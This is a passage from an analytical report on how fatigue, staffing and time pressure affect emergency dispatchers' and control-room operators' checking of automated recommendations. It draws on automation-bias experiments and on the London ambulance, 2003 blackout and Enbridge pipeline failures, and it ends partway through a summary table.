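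### From one night to months of overtime

The Berlin students came to the laboratory after one long day and were paid €150 for a session of under four hours. They could put in extra effort because they would soon be able to sleep. A dispatcher in her third month of mandatory overtime has to make the same effort again the next day. She may also find it harder to recognise her sleep debt. After many short nights, people often stop feeling sleepier even though their attention keeps getting worse, and someone who doesn't feel impaired has no reason to take extra care.

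The workload also differed. The students dealt with about one fault every seven minutes, so three more seconds of checking took up little of their time. The hypothetical dispatcher with 150 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift gets one about every five minutes on average, but she also has to talk to callers and crews, and emergencies come in clusters. The lesser task that the students neglected was an icon, but in a dispatch centre it could be a radio message from an ambulance crew.

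The warning to the students probably mattered too. They had just learned how to check, the researchers had told them to do it, and nobody complained if they were slow. A dispatcher whose manager measures call times has nearly the opposite instructions. To learn how chronic fatigue affects checking, a study would have to follow dispatchers for months, record their sleep, hours and workload, and measure how often they catch known errors. Dispatch centres already hold much of this information in their rosters and software logs.

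### Limits on working hours

Some employers don't have to wait for such a study, because regulators already treat fatigue as a hazard. American nuclear power plants, for example, have fixed limits. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 26.205, which plants have had to follow since 2009, covers control-room operators and several other groups whose work affects safety. It allows them to work at most:

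- 16 hours in any 24;
- 26 hours in any 48;
- 72 hours in any seven days.

They must normally have ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in every nine days. Plants must also guarantee a minimum number of days off, or else keep average hours to 54 a week over periods of up to six weeks. A plant can waive the limits only to deal with a threat to safety or security, and a supervisor must first assess the worker face to face. (A presidential order of May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations, so these numbers may change.)

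The federal rules for pipeline control rooms, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids, leave more to the company. Each company must set its own maximum hours, though it may allow exceptions in an emergency, and must arrange shifts so that controllers have enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. It must also train controllers and supervisors to recognise fatigue. Limits on hours do not address alarm load, but the rules also require the company to review each controller's workload at least once a calendar year and make sure that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them.

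No comparable federal limit applies to 911 centres. Federal labour law generally requires extra pay for work beyond 40 hours a week but does not cap hours. A state law, union contract or local policy may set a cap, but the specialists at 15 of Maryland's 24 centres have no union, and only 31% of respondents to the APCO International survey reported any workplace policy on sleep or naps.

Maryland's 18-hour shifts would break the 16-hour limit for nuclear workers. A dispatcher in Ingham County, Michigan, worked 1,121 hours of overtime in 2016. On top of a 40-hour week, that averages nearly 62 hours a week for the year, well above the 54-hour average allowed for nuclear workers.

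Copying the nuclear limits on working hours would not by itself give dispatchers time to check. If a centre with two empty posts could no longer make anyone stay late, the remaining staff would be better rested, but each would have more calls to handle. A nuclear plant can shut down its reactor if it lacks a qualified crew, while a 911 centre has to keep answering. A limit on hours therefore works best with money to hire people, or an arrangement for a neighbouring centre to take excess calls.

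### Software in place of staff

Managers who cannot recruit may look to software to do some of the work. EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* (2025) describes a growing number of centre leaders who see AI this way. The article draws on a survey by NENA and Carbyne, and Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 9-1-1 Report Finds Burnout* (2025) announced that burnout had replaced staffing shortages as the top concern. Carbyne has products to sell, but public officials, who do not, have reached a similar view of AI. The Maryland workgroup supported a statewide non-emergency number that uses AI to keep routine calls away from 911. This was the last of its 14 recommendations, most of which were about recruiting and keeping people, so the workgroup apparently did not see AI as a substitute for staff.

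Evidence supports the reply. San Diego reported shorter waits after an assistant took over some non-emergency calls, and in Berlin both aids helped tired students deal with faults. The effect on oversight depends on how the centre uses the time it saves.

Suppose six dispatchers work a twelve-hour shift. As in the earlier example, each receives 150 recommendations, three of them wrong, and has 34 minutes for checking. Checks take 45 seconds each and catch 70% of errors. An assistant then takes over enough routine calls to save each dispatcher two hours, for a total of twelve hours, or one person's shift.

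| Who is working | Time for checking, whole room | Errors that pass, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Six dispatchers | 3.4 hours | 14.2 |
| Six dispatchers and the assistant | 15.4 hours, more than enough to check everything | 5.4 |
| Five dispatchers and the assistant | 3.4 hours | 14.2 |
| Five dispatchers | None, with 8.6 hours of other work undone | 18 |

If a centre has lost its sixth dispatcher and cannot find another, the assistant restores the checking that was lost with the post. A centre that still has six dispatchers, or could hire a sixth, gains far more by keeping the post. Cutting it would save a salary, but callers would get no better checking than before.

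The table overstates the assistant's benefits because it leaves out the assistant's mistakes and assumes that the assistant saves time when dispatchers need it. It also treats all calls as equally tiring. If the assistant takes the noise complaints and lost wallets, dispatchers lose the easy calls that may have given them a rest and face a steadier run of overdoses, assaults and cardiac arrests.

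Actual savings may also be much smaller. The assistant in Sparks spent 50 hours on calls in its first two weeks, or about 3.6 hours a day. Staffing one dispatch position around the clock takes 24 hours of work a day, so a city that cut a position because of that figure would lose nearly seven times the hours it had saved.

It is hard to tell from staffing surveys how often software becomes a reason not to hire, because a vacancy rate is the share of authorised posts that are empty. If Maryland's centres abolished 100 of their 185 empty posts after buying a software assistant, their vacancy rate would fall from 14.5% to 7.2% with no more people answering the phone. Hours worked and calls handled per dispatcher would show whether the rate fell because centres hired people or because they abolished posts.

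## When operators follow a wrong recommendation and when they do not

Staffing affects how much time dispatchers have to check recommendations, but even a rested dispatcher with time to spare can follow a wrong recommendation or refuse a right one. Critics of human approval expect dispatchers to accept too many recommendations, whereas staff in Copenhagen and Sweden left useful advice unused. The same dispatcher can make both mistakes on the same shift.

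Suppose two dispatchers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and each follows 870. The first refuses all 100 wrong recommendations and 30 right ones. The second refuses 40 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so she follows 60 that are wrong. Both comply equally often, but the first makes 30 mistakes and the second makes 150. Urging the second dispatcher to trust the software more, or less, would mostly swap one kind of mistake for the other. She needs to get better at telling good advice from bad, and researchers can measure that ability only if they know which recommendations were wrong.

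### How checking turns into glancing

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey gave an influential explanation of why people follow wrong advice. They argued that complacency and most automation bias both result from how operators divide their attention. An operator with several things to watch shifts her attention away from whatever seems to need no supervision.

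Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that could lead operators to follow a wrong recommendation. Each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust, so she puts less effort into checking. Because the tool is usually right, skipping checks usually does no harm, and she learns to check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

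A dispatcher with new address software might begin by reading each address back to the caller, asking for a cross street and opening the map. After 200 correct addresses, she stops asking for the cross street. After 2,000, she still opens the map because the centre's procedure requires it, but she is already thinking about the next question and doesn't notice that the pin is on the wrong side of the river.

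According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Parasuraman and Manzey said operators follow wrong recommendations because of overtrust, which is more trust than the tool's reliability warrants. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka had earlier proposed that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut because looking for evidence is hard work. The two views suggest different remedies, since lowering a dispatcher's trust does not make a slow check faster.

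Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, in which she knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and call the strong form deference. They exclude mistakes that people make under an unreasonable workload, so a dispatcher who accepts wrong recommendations because she has six seconds before the next call would not count as biased.

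### Eighteen right diagnoses and a wrong one

Manzey and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated life-support system like the one in the Berlin sleep-loss experiment. The participants were 56 engineering students who had trained for a day and passed a test. Fourteen diagnosed and repaired faults without help, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. One aid only named the fault, another also listed the steps to take, and the most automated one carried out the steps itself once the student confirmed.

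The computer again logged which readings each student opened and how long they spent on them. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Confirming the simplest faults took two readings, and harder ones took three or four. The hardest took two readings and two adjustments to see how the system responded.

The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. The researchers had warned the students to check every diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

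The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students who had the simplest aid, seven of the 14 who had the list of steps and five of the 14 who had the most automated aid. These counts do not support the researchers' expectation that the most automated aid would mislead the most people, but the groups are too small to show that the three aids were equally risky.

Over time the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort, but they still opened an average of 93.5% of the essential ones. Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

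The aids still prevented more mistakes than they caused. Unaided students chose the wrong repair first for about 9% of the ordinary faults, and aided students for almost none. Over all 19 faults, students averaged roughly 1.7 mistakes without an aid and 0.4 with one. If students always followed wrong diagnoses at the same rate, they would do better without an aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. But this comparison gives every mistake the same weight. In the simulation, a warning light stayed on after a wrong repair and the student could try again, whereas a dispatcher who sends an ambulance to the wrong village may not find out for twenty minutes.

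### What an earlier failure changed

In a second experiment, 88 other students used the most automated aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before it | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
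| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

One early failure by the aid seems to have made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking even as it recovered. This is hard to explain if complacency depends on trust alone. The difference in how often the two groups followed the wrong diagnosis rests on few errors. If two more students in the early-failure group had followed it, chance could easily explain the difference.

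The results give less support to the idea that people gradually check less after a run of correct advice. Students were no more likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more as the session went on, but they did not open fewer essential readings. Perhaps 20 faults in two hours are too few for the effect to appear, since Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits usually develop over months or years.

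The second experiment also tested whether people can look at a reading without taking it in. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had, but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Poor memory doesn't account for these errors, since only 4 of the 77 students who caught the mistake had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. The last of the 11 knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

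Deference was therefore rare, at least in the second experiment. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading, so "negligence" seems a harsh word for what they did. A centre that judged oversight by its software logs would have passed those 16.

The rate at which people follow a first wrong diagnosis varies too much across experiments to apply to a real control room. It was 43% in the first experiment, 20% in the second, and between 21% and 75% in earlier experiments with similar tasks.

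### Control-room simulators with no wrong advice

More recent experiments resemble real control rooms more closely but provide less evidence about wrong advice. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations built a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. For *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance, and the second had the same procedures with alarms coloured by priority. The third read the procedures on a screen. The fourth also had an AI assistant that suggested which steps to take and what values to set.

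Each participant dealt with three equipment failures. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until somebody fixed the fault.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people who had screen procedures with people who also had the assistant. These were probably the third and fourth groups of the 92 participants, so the analysis should not count as a separate experiment. (The paper reports 47 participants but gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which total 48.) People with the assistant reacted and recovered faster and found the work less demanding. But they scored lower on questions about how well they understood the situation, and the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups.

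During the flood of alarms, people using the assistant became less accurate and found the work harder, as they had to change the cooling repeatedly to match its suggestions. They may sometimes have departed from its advice because they couldn't keep up, rather than because they distrusted it.

Abbas and colleagues treated the assistant's suggestions as optimal, so they counted every departure as an error. Their concern about overreliance is reasonable, but their experiment could not detect it because participants never received a wrong suggestion to follow.

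*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports from observation that many participants with the assistant preferred the screen procedures, and some turned to the assistant only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the assistant. Several didn't immediately notice its suggestions. The paper gives no counts for these behaviours, and in all three scenarios the plant equipment failed, not the advice.

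Some people in the Italian simulator rejected the assistant because two sets of written instructions seemed to disagree, whereas students in Berlin overlooked a real contradiction between a diagnosis and a number. Operators can easily see that two instructions differ, even if the difference doesn't matter, but they notice that a number contradicts a diagnosis only if they remember what the number should have been.

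### Ambulance dispatchers and complex events

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, found that ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigned vehicles less when medical emergencies were more complex. Yet help with complex situations is, according to the study, a major reason for buying such a system. The pattern resembles the 1972 observation, quoted by Bainbridge, that operators overrode a computer more often when work was heavy.

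The dispatchers accepted too few recommendations only if the system was better than they were at complex events. For example, the system might pick the best ambulance in 95% of simple events and dispatchers in 90%. In complex events, dispatchers might fall to 80%. If the system falls to 70%, they are right to take over. If it falls only to 85%, they are rejecting better advice when their own choices are less accurate. They would use the system less in both cases, so lower use alone doesn't show whether they accepted too few recommendations.

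Dispatchers consider things that a program may leave out. *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, an interview study of emergency medical dispatchers, found that they try to keep ambulances spread across their area while choosing one for each patient, and that they keep reassessing waiting patients. A program that only minimises travel time might send the last ambulance in a valley to a patient with a sprained ankle. A program that accounts for coverage might recommend a more distant ambulance for good reasons that the dispatcher cannot see. *Between Compliance and Complexity* identifies transparency and trust as critical to using such systems effectively. Transparency would help the dispatcher see those reasons, but with a program that only minimises travel time, it would mainly confirm that the dispatcher was right to ignore the recommendation.

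### Conditions that could explain both patterns

Five conditions could explain why people accept bad advice in one place and refuse good advice in another. Researchers have tested some of them much more directly than others.

| Condition | What researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are false | Neither dispatch trial varied it | No direct evidence |
| Cost of checking | Manzey and colleagues used faults that took more or fewer steps to check | Students completed 97.6% of the essential checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest |
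| Difficulty of the case | *Between Compliance and Complexity* covered events of differing complexity | Dispatchers used the system less in complex events |
| Visible contrary evidence | The Berlin experiments did not vary it | No direct evidence |
| Format of the advice | Manzey and colleagues compared three aids | No clear difference in how many students followed the wrong diagnosis |

False alerts may explain much of the contrast between Berlin and Copenhagen. In Berlin, an alarm always meant that something was wrong, and only the diagnosis could be mistaken. The students were learning that the system was usually right, while the Copenhagen dispatchers saw mostly false alerts and were learning to expect them.

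Bad experiences with a tool can lead people to check it more carefully or to reject it outright. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a program make mistakes stop using its advice even though it still outperforms them. The Berlin students responded to an early failure by checking more, possibly because their checks gave a definite answer. Questioning a caller again may settle nothing, so a dispatcher who distrusts an alert can do little except ignore it. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies varied how conclusive a check was.

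The effort of checking a recommendation also depends on when it appears. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes dispatchers who decide whether to send specialist teams. They choose a call from a list, read its details, and may then listen to the audio or ask somebody at the scene for live video. If software recommends a team as soon as the call appears on the list, the dispatcher has not yet seen anything that could contradict it. She would have to take two or three more steps to find a reason to disagree, with other calls still on the list.

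Skitka's research suggests that the effect of trust on whether people follow wrong advice may depend on how hard the advice is to check. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, when the contrary evidence was easy to see, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed the advice. When evidence was harder to obtain, their vigilance and effort mattered more. Putting a reading next to a recommendation might therefore help a busy dispatcher, but not one who assumes the computer is right.

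People may not act on contrary evidence even when it is on the display. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly recommended that pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Because both groups had the instruments available, the study tested the effect of the checklist more than the effect of the evidence.

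The Berlin result on the format of advice conflicts with other research. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but the one that recommended a response did more harm. Pilots followed its recommendations even when they could feel the aircraft behaving differently from what the aid implied.

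Timing may also matter. In the 2012 experiment, students with the most automated aid could confirm a diagnosis at once, and they ordered repairs after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for students with the other aids. An earlier experiment used an aid that acted after a fixed delay unless the student vetoed it. Those students spent more time checking than students who had to act themselves, perhaps because approving quickly would not have saved time. That result is hard to interpret because time pressure differed and practice effects were strong.

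### A field test with known errors

Researchers could measure both kinds of mistake in a field study by planting wrong recommendations in live work. Ambulance assignment would suit this better than medical advice because a computer can often determine immediately that one vehicle is much further away than another. On a small random share of calls, the program would recommend the more distant ambulance. If the dispatcher accepted, the program would correct the choice before the order reached the crew and tell her what had happened. The researchers would record what she had opened and how long she had looked at it, count how often she refused correct recommendations, and compare the results for simple and complex events.

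Finding out whether dispatchers follow 20% of planted errors in simple events and 40% in complex ones, or the other way round, would take about 80 planted errors in each type of event. If 2% of recommendations were planted errors, that would require about 8,000 recommendations, or 54 of the hypothetical shifts with 150 recommendations each. In practice it would take more, because one dispatcher's decisions tend to resemble each other.

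The larger difficulty is that planting errors changes how dispatchers behave. A single early failure made the Berlin students more careful, so only the first planted error would show how a dispatcher normally works. Later ones would show how well dispatchers check when they know they are being tested. With one error per person, the study would need about 160 dispatchers. The Paris fire brigade's call centre has 150, so several centres would have to take part.

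Researchers could not safely give staff false reassurance about a possible cardiac arrest on purpose, so for medical advice they would have to rely on mistakes the software makes on its own. They could show or hide recommendations at random, as the Swedish trial did, and track patients into hospital to learn which recommendations had been right. They would then report separately how often staff followed the right recommendations and the wrong ones, and how serious each mistake was.

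## Whether supervisors and second checkers can reverse a decision in time

When a dispatcher accepts a wrong recommendation, someone else could usually still stop it. Most centres have a shift supervisor, and many control rooms have a specialist whom operators consult when the readings make no sense. But a second person can help only if the case reaches them early enough and they can see something the first person missed.

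Suppose a woman rings because her husband is suddenly confused. She says "he's not diabetic", but the transcription software drops the "not", and the assistant suggests low blood sugar at medium priority. The dispatcher accepts the suggestion, but the man is having a stroke. Four minutes later his wife rings again, and the supervisor opens the case. He reads a summary, "known diabetic, confused, breathing normally", which the same software wrote from the same transcript. It fits the suggested diagnosis. The missing "not" is only in the recording, which takes two minutes to play.

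Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, worries about the same problem in nuclear regulation, where reviewers may come to read AI summaries of very long technical submissions. A summary can lock in a reviewer's idea of what the problem is, and if the software doesn't mention an issue, the reviewer may take that as evidence that there isn't one. Stein concedes there is little direct evidence yet, because few regulators use such tools on a large scale.

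The supervisor also has more to watch than any dispatcher. If six dispatchers each get 150 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, he is responsible for 900, or one every 48 seconds. Checking them all at 45 seconds each would take more than eleven hours. On the figures used earlier for a busy room, about 14 of the 18 wrong recommendations get past the dispatchers. In a spare hour he could check 80 cases. If he chose them at random and spotted errors as well as the dispatchers do, he would catch slightly less than one error on average.

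Even if a supervisor catches a dispatch error, the correction may come too late. Suppose the nearest ambulance is sent north to a patient with a sprained wrist while a stroke patient waits to the south. After five minutes the crew is five minutes further from the stroke patient, so turning round then gets them to him ten minutes later than the right decision would have. Each further minute of hesitation adds two minutes to the delay. The supervisor can take time to play the recording and be surer, or act now and risk taking the ambulance from the patient who needs it more.

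A supervisor or second checker may have to explain overriding the software and the dispatcher, but not agreeing with them. Requiring an explanation in both cases seems fairer, though it may not make people check more. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and the reason may be that careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

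### Experiments under time pressure

Time pressure could make people rely on the software more, because checking its advice takes time, or less, because reading and weighing that advice also takes time. There is experimental evidence for both effects.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task using a diagnostic aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

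In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people inspect X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the person's own inspection, the shorter time worsened performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only the people without an aid. The shorter time did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

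*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rieger and Manzey's study, as background to its own experiment, as a case of people relying less on automation when time was short. But Rieger and Manzey's main results concern accuracy, which can fall because people ignore good advice or because they search badly. Their finding about order is more useful here, because a supervisor nearly always sees the recommendation before the evidence, and in that order the aid gave no protection against time pressure.

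In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 people who work in pathology, most of them for more than 15 years, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. About two weeks later they did it again, this time with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The estimates came from a real program, and only about half of them were highly accurate.

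The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance between a person's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the program's. A score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the program's. Someone who first said 20%, saw the program's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

| Result | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
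|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average reliance on AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements that became wrong after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The increase in reliance is the best-supported time-pressure result (p = 0.017). The researchers also counted how often people changed a right judgement to a wrong one, treating a judgement as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. Time pressure made no difference to that count. It seemed to make those errors larger, but each group made only 19, which varied widely in size, so chance could easily explain the difference.

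The overall rate of 7% understates the danger of wrong advice, because the program was right in many of the 560 judgements. But some people might have changed their answer after two weeks even without AI, because estimating tumour cells is hard and experts often disagree. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on the screen, and the same is true of dispatchers.

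The drone and pathology results suggest that people rely more on whatever tool they have when they are rushed. If so, a manager who sees staff follow the software sensibly in a quiet week has learned little about how they will use it on a busy night like New Year's Eve. On such a night, a good tool could protect more patients than in the quiet week and a poor one could do more harm, and the supervisor has the least time to check.

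### Two people at one screen

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that pairs followed wrong advice and missed unannounced events as often as people working alone.

In the experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, flew four simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid prompted them to press a button when, for instance, a gauge went into the red. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

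On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If each member of a pair had checked independently and followed wrong instructions at that rate, both would have followed a given one only 29% of the time, or fewer than two out of six. The pairs' actual rate was nowhere near that low, so the second person's check must have added very little to the first.

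The design explains part of this. The co-pilot had to do 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the flight, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot. Real supervisors also have other work and often have to act through somebody else. Skitka points to earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group. In one of those studies, which involved spotting brief flashes on a screen, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people on their own.

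Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Warning them about the two kinds of automation error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Students working for course credit do not represent dispatchers well. In a parallel NASA study, pairs of professional pilots made such errors too, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison. The student experiment also showed both people the same screen at the same time. Its results apply less to a supervisor who listens to the stroke call before reading the summary, since he would have evidence that the dispatcher's screen left out.

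### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service began to rely fully on new dispatch software at 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), staff had used the program for months, but with paper copies of each call. In each of three divisions, an allocator had worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, and they could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override the computer's choice of ambulance.

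That morning the service stopped using paper, merged the three divisions, rearranged the room, separated allocators from radio operators, and allowed only the computer's proposed allocations. The software still had 81 known problems, two of which the service had classed as severe.

At first there were few calls, and staff coped. The program relied on accurate data about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. The data became wrong when a crew drove through a radio black spot or pressed its status buttons in the wrong order. The program then sent two vehicles to one patient or chose an ambulance that was not the closest. With fewer vehicles listed as free, it proposed more distant ones and took longer to calculate each proposal.

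Each inconsistency produced an exception message for staff to deal with. Unhandled messages produced more messages, and messages scrolled off the top of the screen. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and the phone lines filled up. At the worst point on 26 October, the average call rang for about ten minutes before anyone answered. Allowing for the repeat calls, demand on these days was only 6% above the October average.

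The allocators saw the delays and the growing lists but could no longer correct the underlying information quickly. Staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more calls without an ambulance.

Senior people could have intervened much earlier. The service's board knew of continuing problems but accepted executives' assurances and never commissioned a full independent review. Many managers and staff believed that nobody could challenge the deadlines set at the top. Afterwards, management repeatedly blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the system, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The inquiry team found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse and thought it could have been only one of many causes.

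On 28 October a minister told Parliament that the control centre would speak directly to crews where necessary from 11 p.m. that night (Hansard, 1992). This let staff find out where an ambulance was without relying on the computer. A week later, on 4 November, a small programming error crashed the program, and the poorly tested backup did not take over. Staff went back to pen and paper, according to The Independent. In one way the crash was easier to deal with than the October failure, when the computer had technically kept working as designed.

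### Ohio, August 2003

Unlike in London, where every screen showed the trouble, the control room screens at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, looked normal while the grid was failing. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the problem began at 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, when the company's alarm software stopped working without any warning to the operators.

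A neighbouring utility rang at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and took no action. Technicians restarted a failed server but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The alarms were still not working. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. At around 3:42, after several more calls from outside, an operator finally told the technicians that the computers did not seem to be updating.

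The Midwest Independent System Operator, a regional body, was supposed to provide a second check, but its network state estimator was also out of action for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a fault and forgotten to switch them back on. When the regional operator called FirstEnergy at 3:36 p.m. about the danger of losing a particular line, that line had already been out for four minutes.

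The operator discovered the problem about 24 minutes before the cascade at about 4:06 p.m. By about 3:46, according to the task force, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. An operator would have had to black out a large part of both cities based on phone calls that his own screens did not support. Nobody cut the demand, and about 50 million people lost power.

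Another experiment in Skitka's NASA report shows how easily people assume nothing is wrong when an automated aid gives no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students who had to watch the gauges without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid still raised the number of correct responses over all 100 events from about 84 to 89. FirstEnergy's operators had no such benefit because their alarms had stopped altogether.

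### Marshall, Michigan, July 2010

An oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge broke at Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The alarms worked, but there was a dispute about what they meant. For over 17 hours, nobody in the company's control room in Edmonton realised the pipeline had broken, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

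Operators thought the alarms came from column separation, a bubble in the oil that also disrupts the calculations of leak-detection software. Operators clear a bubble by pumping in more oil, which is about the worst response to a broken pipe. The next shift restarted the line twice. Michigan Public (2012) reports that the pumps ran for an hour the first time and at least 45 minutes the second.

Several people suspected a leak. In a recorded call published by The Tyee (2012), somebody in the control centre considered a bubble, then added, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 7:09 a.m., an operator told his colleague at the Sarnia terminal, the far end of the line, about the second restart. The colleague could hardly believe it, and later told investigators that he had already raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the leak-detection analyst, who dismissed it.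 He was also busy with other matters.

A shift at Enbridge had 22 operators, two leads and one analyst, and staff relied heavily on the analyst's interpretation of leak alarms. The NTSB concluded that they trusted his flawed interpretation more than plainer signs of a leak, such as zero pressure in the pipe. Enbridge required staff to shut down a line after ten minutes of uncertainty, but they had become used to not following this rule.

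The shift changes made a correction less likely. Each new team took over the previous team's explanation along with the alarms, and the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) describes the handovers as adding to the confusion. Jacobs (2012) reports a remark that even the experienced people in the room tended to have only three or four years of experience. Meanwhile, people in Marshall kept reporting a strong smell of gas, and many of them did not know there was a pipeline nearby.

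At 11:17 a.m. on 26 July, someone called Enbridge's emergency line to report the oil, and staff closed off the broken section within minutes, according to the National Energy Board, Canada's pipeline regulator at the time. By then about 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of which Enbridge had pumped in during the two restarts. Anyone who had prevented the restarts, even hours after the pipe broke, could therefore have kept about 680,000 gallons out of the wetland and the river.

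Stopping would have been reasonable even if a leak had seemed unlikely. Suppose leaving the line shut for an inspection costs $5 million and restarting a broken line adds $500 million in damage. Stopping is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a leak exceeds about 1%, so even an analyst who was 90% sure about the bubble should have advised against pumping. Both dollar amounts in this example are invented, but the actual cleanup had cost more than $767 million by July 2012.

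### Where the three failures came from

The table separates the contributions of the software, the people on shift and the organisation that had set up their work.

| | Software | People on shift | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Needed nearly perfect data and slowed down as errors built up | Some crews reported their status late or wrongly, and staff cleared a queue of warnings | Removed the paper and the freedom to override, with serious faults still open |
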